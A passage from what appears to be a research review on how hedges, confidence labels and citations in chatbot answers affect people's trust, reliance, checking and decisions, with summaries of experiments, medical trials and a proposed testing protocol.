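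Matched wording closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM 2. On trivia questions, readers' ECE was lower than GPT-4o mini's own, which was possible because the model was underconfident on those questions.

Readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the hedges matched the model's internal confidence, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.69. When the same hedges were used without regard to that confidence, the AUROC was 0.54 to 0.57, slightly worse than with ordinary explanations, so more hedging alone doesn't explain the improvement.

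The figures for matched wording are probably somewhat too good, because the researchers chose the thresholds that performed best on the same ratings they used to report the results. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an AUROC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20, which is still better than with ordinary explanations. But only 52% of the threshold settings gave at least moderate evidence of a higher AUROC.

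The simulation also can't show how people would respond to reliable hedges over time. Participants saw "I am sure" on doubtful answers as often as on safe ones, and someone whose chatbot hedged reliably might learn to pay more attention to its wording. All three models are old, so the size of the gaps may be different with newer models, though people's reactions to length and hedges have probably changed less.

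Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge whether the model was right, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers after reading the model's. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the model 52%. With PaLM 2, they were right 45% of the time and the model 47%. They agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. A reader can learn from a hedge that option C is doubtful, but one who doesn't know the subject still has to guess among A, B and D.

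### One screenshot for each of 5,151 people

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied signs of confidence and sources in a chatbot's interface. Four of the six authors list an affiliation with Meta, which has its own chatbot, and the other two are at the University of Copenhagen.

They began by interviewing eight people aged 16 to 29 and showing them mock-ups with labels such as "high confidence" and "85%". Everyone wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the figure would mean:

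- the probability that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- a sign that the chatbot has already checked the answer

Several people switched between meanings of "85%" within a single interview. These meanings lead to different behaviour. Someone who takes the figure as a probability expects about 15 wrong answers in every 100, while someone who takes it as the share of the text that is accurate expects a small mistake in each answer. The belief that the chatbot has already checked its answer is the most dangerous of the four, because it gives people no reason to check for themselves.

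A survey of 1,000 American adults who use chatbots at least monthly suggests that many want to know when a chatbot isn't confident. For health questions, 79% considered this important, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for games and role-play.

The experiment had 5,151 participants, each of whom saw one screenshot for at least 30 seconds. It showed a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong dose, for example, began at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The reply came with one of these:

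- no indicator
- a label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- source icons
- source icons and a sentence expressing high or low confidence

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then found out whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

| Comparison | Average ratings | Effect size (d) |
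|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: high-confidence or low-confidence indicator | 3.77 or 3.62 | about 0.17 |
| Accuracy: right or wrong answer | 3.78 or 3.63 | 0.16 |
| Trust before the truth was known: label or percentage | label higher | 0.13 |
| Trust after the truth was known: right or wrong answer | right much higher | 1.94 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. When d is 0.17, a random person who saw a high-confidence indicator would rate accuracy higher than a random person who saw a low-confidence one about 55% of the time, ignoring ties. When d is 1.94, this rises to about 91%. Even with low-confidence indicators, the average accuracy rating stayed well above 3, the midpoint of the scale. The kind of indicator made little difference, and ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator.

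The differences between the kinds of indicator disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right. This is not a serious failing, since an indicator, like a forecast, is useful before the result is known. But it suggests that seeing an indicator once leaves no lasting impression of the chatbot.

Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer turned out to be wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. Averaged over right and wrong answers, it fell by 0.57 after a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors reduce trust more, and suggest that conservative indicators may be better. But high-confidence indicators had generally made people more favourable before they learned whether the answer was right, so their trust had more room to fall. Deliberately low figures would also discourage readers from relying on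 many good answers.

Warren and colleagues' tests give little support to their suggestion that the confidence indicators were less effective on the medical question. People rated the medical answers as less accurate overall, but the difference in ratings between high-confidence and low-confidence answers did not vary significantly by topic.

The hedges had a much clearer effect in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, and differences in design may explain why. Their participants read 40 replies that each opened with a hedge, and could compare the different hedges. People in the larger experiment saw a single static image and had no decision to make. Some of its wording was also odd, such as the low-confidence physics answer, which included a warning about possible "disagreement in the math world" over a textbook formula. Everyday chatbot users see many replies but don't rate each one,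 so their reactions may fall between those of the two groups.

### The same choices from a person and a machine

People may expect a machine to be confident before it has expressed any confidence. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments in which participants mostly watched others make choices and rated how confident they seemed, from 0 to 100. In the first, 113 people watched "another person" and "a robot" pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers generated both sets of choices and response times from the same human data, so the "person" and the "robot" performed equally well.

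| Task | "Another person" | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Find the pattern, "robot" with human-like behaviour | 45.7 | 54.2 |
| Find the pattern, "robot" with faster, steadier responses | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| Find the pattern, "computer algorithm", no picture of it | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Pick the country with the larger or smaller population | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| Name the emotion on a face | 70.3 | 69.9 |

In each row, the person and the machine behaved alike, but participants saw the machine as more confident in every task with an objective answer. Perceived confidence did not differ overall in the task on emotions, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be good at reading faces.

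To test whether such expectations cause the bias, Colombatto and Fleming had participants watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the algorithm that had started out better as more confident (58.9 versus 55.1). So beliefs about accuracy cause at least part of the bias.

The machines in these experiments chose between options rather than writing text, so it isn't clear how large the bias would be for a chatbot. The ratings also measure how sure the machine seemed, not how likely people thought it was to be right. If the bias extends to chatbots, a reply without hedges may sound surer than the same sentence from a person. A developer who relies on a survey of what "probably" means when people say it could then misjudge how it sounds from a chatbot.

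Where response times varied, participants also rated faster choices as more confident, whether a person or a machine made them. A chatbot's speed can depend on how busy the servers are, so users might mistake a server delay for doubt.

### A protocol for testing hedges

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot's hedges improve what people believe about medicines. She could take 200 questions from real users, have pharmacists grade the answers and estimate the model's internal confidence in each. She should keep the natural mix of easy and hard questions, or weight the results to restore it. Each answer then needs four versions that make the same claim:

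1. no hedge
2. a hedge that matches the internal confidence
3. one of the same hedges, shuffled at random among the answers
4. a percentage that matches the internal confidence

The shuffled version shows whether hedges inform readers or only make them more cautious. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 60 are right. Of the 50 it leaves unhedged, 45 are right, and of the 50 it hedges, 15 are right. Readers judge every unhedged answer 90% likely to be right and every hedged one 50% likely.

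| Version | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled hedges | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Matched hedges | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

Shuffled hedges lower both the ECE and the Brier score, although they carry no information about which answers are right. They help only because readers trusted the unhedged answers too much. A developer who compared matched hedges with no hedges would credit the matching with all of the improvement in ECE, when half of it came from readers being more cautious in general. Only the matched hedges raise the AUROC.

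The main question should be "What is the chance that this answer is right, from 0 to 100?" Responses to it can be scored against the truth, unlike trust ratings from 1 to 5. Participants should respond before they learn the correct answer. If the reply contains a percentage, they should finish by choosing what it meant from the four readings in the interviews.

Several other influences need controls:

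| Influence | Control |
|---|---|
| Length | Keep all versions within a few words of each other, and test longer ones separately |
| Reasons that change along with the hedge | Edit the hedge into a fixed text instead of asking the model for a new reply |
| What people already know | Ask some of them how likely the claim is before they read the reply |
| Beliefs about AI | Describe the chatbot in the same words to everyone, or tell everyone its overall accuracy |
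| Speed | Show every reply after the same delay |
| Order | Randomize it, and compare early ratings with late ones |
| Thresholds for choosing hedges | Set them on half of the questions and report results on the other half |

No participant should see two versions of the same answer, because the contrast would reveal the purpose of the test. A group whose members each rate only one reply would show how people react before they have other hedges to compare. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17, this group needs about 550 people for each of the two versions being compared. Because some participants will have read false advice about real drugs, everyone should get the correct answers at the end.

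Asking readers how sure the chatbot sounded can also help show where a hedge failed. If they rate a wrong answer as 90% likely to be right and say the chatbot sounded certain, the hedge was too weak or they missed it. If they say it sounded doubtful but still rate the answer as 90% likely to be right, they understood the hedge and discounted it, so stronger wording may not help.

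## Measuring whether people decide and check better

Suppose a hedge lowers the woman's confidence in "ibuprofen and sertraline do not interact" from 90% to 60%. If she takes both tablets anyway, the hedge has made her belief more accurate but hasn't protected her. If it also makes her ignore the chatbot's correct advice about the maximum dose, she may end up worse off. A survey of trust or confidence would miss both outcomes.

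People can trust an AI system more without making better decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI system had drawn on spinal scans. When the system also displayed its uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Both changes could have occurred because the physicians had learned which outlines to accept or because they had stopped looking closely.

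Trust and behaviour can also move in opposite directions. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat remotely in which higher agreement with the AI went with lower trust in it. The AI's recommendations were always right, so higher agreement meant better decisions, which the trust ratings did not reflect.

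### Four outcomes to count

Four outcomes show more directly whether a hedge helps:

- how often people accept right answers (rejecting them is underreliance)
- how often they reject wrong answers (accepting them is overreliance)
- whether they check when checking is worth the effort
- how often their final decision is right

Agreement with the AI is only a rough measure of the first two, because people may have reached the same answer on their own. Some researchers therefore ask for a decision before and after the advice, and calculate two shares:

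relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the right answer / cases where she starts wrong and the advice is right

relative self-reliance = cases where she keeps the right answer / cases where she starts right and the advice is wrong

Checking is harder to score, since more of it isn't always better. As before, suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses c points and ignoring the answer scores 0. A check costs k points in time and effort, and always reveals the truth. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average scores are:

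- act without checking: p − c(1 − p)
- check, and act only if the answer is right: p − k
- ignore the answer: 0

Checking is the best choice when k is smaller than both c(1 − p) and p. With k = 0.2, a quiz answer (c = 0.5) is worth checking if its chance of being right is between 20% and 60%. For a question about medicines (c = 4), the range is 20% to 95%. An answer marked "about 70% sure" is worth checking with a pharmacist if it is about medicines, but not worth checking if it is for a quiz. A link that makes checking easier lowers k and widens both ranges. A check that often fails to settle the question is worth less.

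### When the AI always has an answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows how people can behave when advice comes without useful hedges. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. In the first experiment, people working alone declined 36% of the questions, while people who could ask a language model declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

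The researchers chose these questions because their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong. This choice rules out the possibility that people were sensibly deferring to a reliable source, but it also means the results can't show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. Three stronger models the researchers tested, including GPT-5.5, were often right on every question except the hardest.

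Without money at stake, people working alone got 27.5% of the questions right, while people with access to the AI got 9.2% right. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have led them to give wrong answers to some questions they would have got right alone, as well as to answer some they would have skipped.

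In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering then pays only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. When the screen repeated this rule at every question, the results were:

| | Right | Declined | Wrong | Average result over six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 27% | 41% | 32% | −3 cents |
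| With access to AI | 16% | 8% | 76% | −36 cents |

The last two columns follow from the first two. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. The payments made people who had the AI somewhat more careful. They asked it for advice less often (4.5 times instead of 5.3), declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%.

People also rarely declined questions when they got advice they hadn't asked for. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and without payments people declined only 1% of questions, compared with 35% for people working alone.

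IBM Think, which interviewed Capraro, reports that the paper has not yet been peer reviewed and that the experiments didn't test uncertainty labels or source links. The experiments provide a baseline for hedging, but no evidence that hedges would restore people's willingness to say "I don't know".

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges directly in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They had 404 people in the United States answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional search engine called AI System A, whose replies came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Four of the eight replies were wrong. Participants could also follow links or search the internet.

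One group saw the AI's replies without hedges. For two others, half the replies began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). A fourth group had no AI. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| | No AI | No hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
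|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 94 | 92 |
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Right answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Said they had searched the internet | 92.9% | 19.1% | 23.2% | 27.0% |

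Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9. They also lowered confidence in the AI's answers and people's wish to use the system. All four differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges moved agreement, confidence in the AI and accuracy in the same directions, but not significantly. The two kinds of hedge differed significantly only in people's wish to use the system, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" leads to better decisions than "It's not clear".

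People without the AI were the most accurate overall, but the AI was wrong half the time. When it was right, people who saw its unhedged replies got 88.5% of the questions right, compared with 77.9% for people without it. When it was wrong, those figures were 33.0% and 64.7%. Adding first-person hedges to the wrong replies raised accuracy from 33.0% to only 52.0%.

Random hedges can't help people spot the wrong replies, so something else must explain the gain in accuracy. People in the first-person group got 75.7% of the questions right when the reply had a hedge and 73.6% when it didn't. The group that never saw a hedge got only 63.9% right, although these figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough. The hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, which would also explain why they were less keen to use it. General wariness helps when half the answers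 are wrong, but it would be a poor response to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

The evidence that individual hedges prompt checking is mixed. In the group that saw first-person hedges, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged replies and 23% of unhedged ones. In the group that saw impersonal hedges, they spent 2.2 minutes on a question with a hedged reply and 1.8 minutes on one without. Neither kind of hedge clearly changed both reported searching and time spent.

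### When a hedge does more harm than good

Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged replies within each group. When a reply was right, an impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, or 11.7 fewer right decisions per 100 replies. The same hedge on a wrong reply raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, or 15.2 more right decisions per 100. With equal numbers of right and wrong replies, the net gain would be (15.2 − 11.7) / 2, or about 1.8 percentage points.

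Now suppose a better chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, and people react to its hedges in the same way.

| Which answers get a hedge | Right decisions lost | Right decisions gained | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 (800 right, 200 wrong) | 94 | 30 | −63 |
| 200 at random (160 right, 40 wrong) | 19 | 6 | −13 |
| 200 doubtful ones (50 right, 150 wrong) | 6 | 23 | +17 |

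The figures are rounded. The hedges reduce overreliance in every row, but they improve people's decisions only in the last row, where most of the hedged answers are wrong. If people react this way, a hedge improves accuracy only when fewer than 57% of the hedged answers are right, since 15.2 / (15.2 + 11.7) = 0.57.

This threshold depends on the stakes. If accepting a wrong answer does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, hedging helps as long as fewer than 84% of the hedged answers are right. A medical chatbot can therefore hedge more freely than a quiz assistant, but it still shouldn't hedge answers that are almost certainly right. The exact thresholds are uncertain because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions.

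### Marking words, arguments or the whole answer

A hedge at the start of a reply applies to the whole reply. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show which parts are uncertain. The study recruited people with a degree, and its 192 participants lived in the United States and did not have medical jobs. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of replies from GPT-4o mini, four of which were right and four wrong. Participants could open the links in each reply or use a search panel beside it.

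Each of the four groups had 48 people. The first saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a single percentage for the whole answer, shown as a bar. The third saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage, which the researchers call relation-level uncertainty. The fourth saw the answer with each word shaded according to its token probability, with darker red for lower probabilities.

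| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Relations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Opened a link | 56% | no clear change | 32% | no clear change |
| Searched the web | 34% | no clear change | 25% | no clear change |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Right answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Marking tokens significantly raised agreement with the AI. People agreed more with both right replies (89% instead of 83%) and wrong ones (57% instead of 52%), though the paper's table gives a larger rise for wrong replies, from 47% to 58%. Some participants found that the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise". Agreement may have risen because marking only a few words in red makes the rest of an answer look safe. In the code-completion experiment described at the beginning, highlighting low-probability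 tokens didn't help much either.

Marking relations led people to check outside sources less, perhaps because they treated the diagram as a check in itself. But the checks they did make were better targeted at the AI's errors. They searched the web on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while people who saw no uncertainty didn't search significantly more when the AI was wrong.

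Marks on relations and marks on the whole answer both lowered people's confidence in their own answers. This could be useful, since people who saw no marks rated their confidence 4.25 out of 5 on average while getting a third of the questions wrong. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the questions right.

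The experiment can't isolate the effect of where the doubt appears, because the bar, the diagram and the red shading also look different, and the diagram rearranges the answer into a main claim and separate arguments. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that this is realistic because each kind of uncertainty needs its own display. They also left the model's confidence uncalibrated, so the marks may have been in the wrong places. With 48 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

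### Hedges in ordinary conversations

People in an experiment know that someone is watching how they use the answers. Biswas and Lin's *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) instead examined 489,283 chatbot answers from two collections of real conversations, each paired with the user's next message. In about three quarters of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified these replies as checking ("Are you sure?"), challenging ("The notice says Monday") or accepting (carrying on without visible doubt). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

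Users were slightly more likely to check or challenge hedged answers than unhedged ones. After adjusting for topic, length, model and other factors, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high for hedged answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. For example, if 10 users checked unhedged answers for every 100 who accepted them, 11 would check hedged answers for every 100 who accepted them. The figure for checking was higher, at 1.23, for answers that advised the user to verify something. In conversations about technical problems, users checked hedged answers more (1.08) but challenged them less (0.86), perhaps because a person fixing a computer can respond to "this may be the driver" by asking how to find out.

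These data show what people type when no researcher has set them a task. They also show that many answers give people little to check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% figure is probably too high, since only about two thirds of the detections that the researchers inspected were correct, but the gap remains large.

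The conversations don't show whether hedges caused the extra checking. Models may hedge more on difficult questions, which users would question anyway. The records also omit clicks on sources and searches outside the chat. If the woman reads "I'm not sure, so ask a pharmacist" and phones one, the data don't include her reaction unless she writes another message. If that message asks a new question, the classifier may count her as accepting the answer. Biswas and Lin also didn't assess whether the answers were right, so the results don't show whether users questioned the wrong ones.

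Users' habits seem to matter more than any single hedge. In the 10% of longer conversations where users showed the most doubt, they checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers. An average over all users can hide such differences, and it can also hide a group that never checks anything.

### Trials with doctors and medical students

Professionals have more knowledge to set against an AI's advice, and more reason to be careful. The trials below mostly compare advice with no advice, or right advice with wrong, so they concern hedging only indirectly. They do show which of the two errors a hedge would need to correct. Two of them report the shares defined earlier:

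| Participants and advice | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, all answers from a language model | 64% | 65% |
| Physicians, answers without a supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| Physicians, answers with a supporting citation | 77% | 35% |
| Dermatologists, advice from a diagnostic system | 10% | 86% |

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) analyses 736 pairs of physicians' decisions, with one decision in each pair made without the model and one with it. Physicians were more likely to accept advice that came with citations, whether it was right or wrong. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways too, but the citations clearly didn't keep these physicians from accepting wrong advice.

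The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by contrast, relied too little on advice. They switched to the right advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases where it would have corrected them, and abandoned a right answer in 82 of 569 cases where the advice was wrong. More hedging would probably have helped them little, because they were already ignoring most of the advice that could have corrected them.

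Expertise explains part of the difference between studies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

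How well medical students diagnose with AI help depends heavily on the quality of the advice. In a trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. After misleading explanations, the students' confidence didn't reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones. By contrast, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that 91% of students with a language model listed the right diagnosis in their top five, against 47% of those without. The students with the model also took longer, 505 seconds per case instead of 287. A hedge would be most useful to students like those in the first trial, who had trouble recognizing bad advice.

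More experienced doctors may fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which the median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), trials published in 2025 and 2026 found clearer benefits for physicians, but the physicians with AI still didn't reliably outperform the AI alone. In such cases, hedging right answers could easily do more harm than good.

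A model can also express doubt by listing alternatives, but this may not improve decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received a list of possible diagnoses for radiology cases were 2.5 points more accurate than those without advice (95% confidence interval: −4 to 9 points), so the list may have made no difference.

Higher stakes should make people check more, and some people say they do. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries, and 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation, for example by trusting a chatbot less on important decisions. The survey did not observe their behaviour. The 10-cent payments in the film experiments did change behaviour, but left most of the AI's effect in place. The dermatology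 paper suggests that doctors' caution partly reflects the risks of their work, though its web-based experiment put no patients at risk. Doctors may bring habits from the clinic to the test, or they may trust the system less.

Even knowledgeable people who intend to check an answer may not do so if checking is too hard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer more to automated advice as it becomes harder to verify independently. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again, but a patient reading about a rare drug interaction may not know where to start. For her, "I'm not sure, and the interaction section of the leaflet will settle it" is more useful than a hedge alone, because it tells her where to look.

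General warnings may have little effect. *Study published: Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research centre TRR 318, reports an experiment in which telling people to be sceptical hardly changed how they used AI advice. Participants did trust the AI less as its errors increased, but their trust didn't fully recover when its advice improved. People who have learned to distrust a system may therefore keep rejecting its good advice.

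Doctors may behave differently in clinics than in tests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real consultations, in which a chatbot prepared an assessment for the doctor. A classifier couldn't reliably tell notes by doctors who received the assessment from notes by doctors who didn't, which suggests that doctors weren't just copying the assessment. But the notes could also look alike if doctors had ignored useful assessments. To tell whether doctors used the assessments carefully or ignored them, researchers would have to record what each doctor thought before reading the assessment and establish which diagnoses were right.
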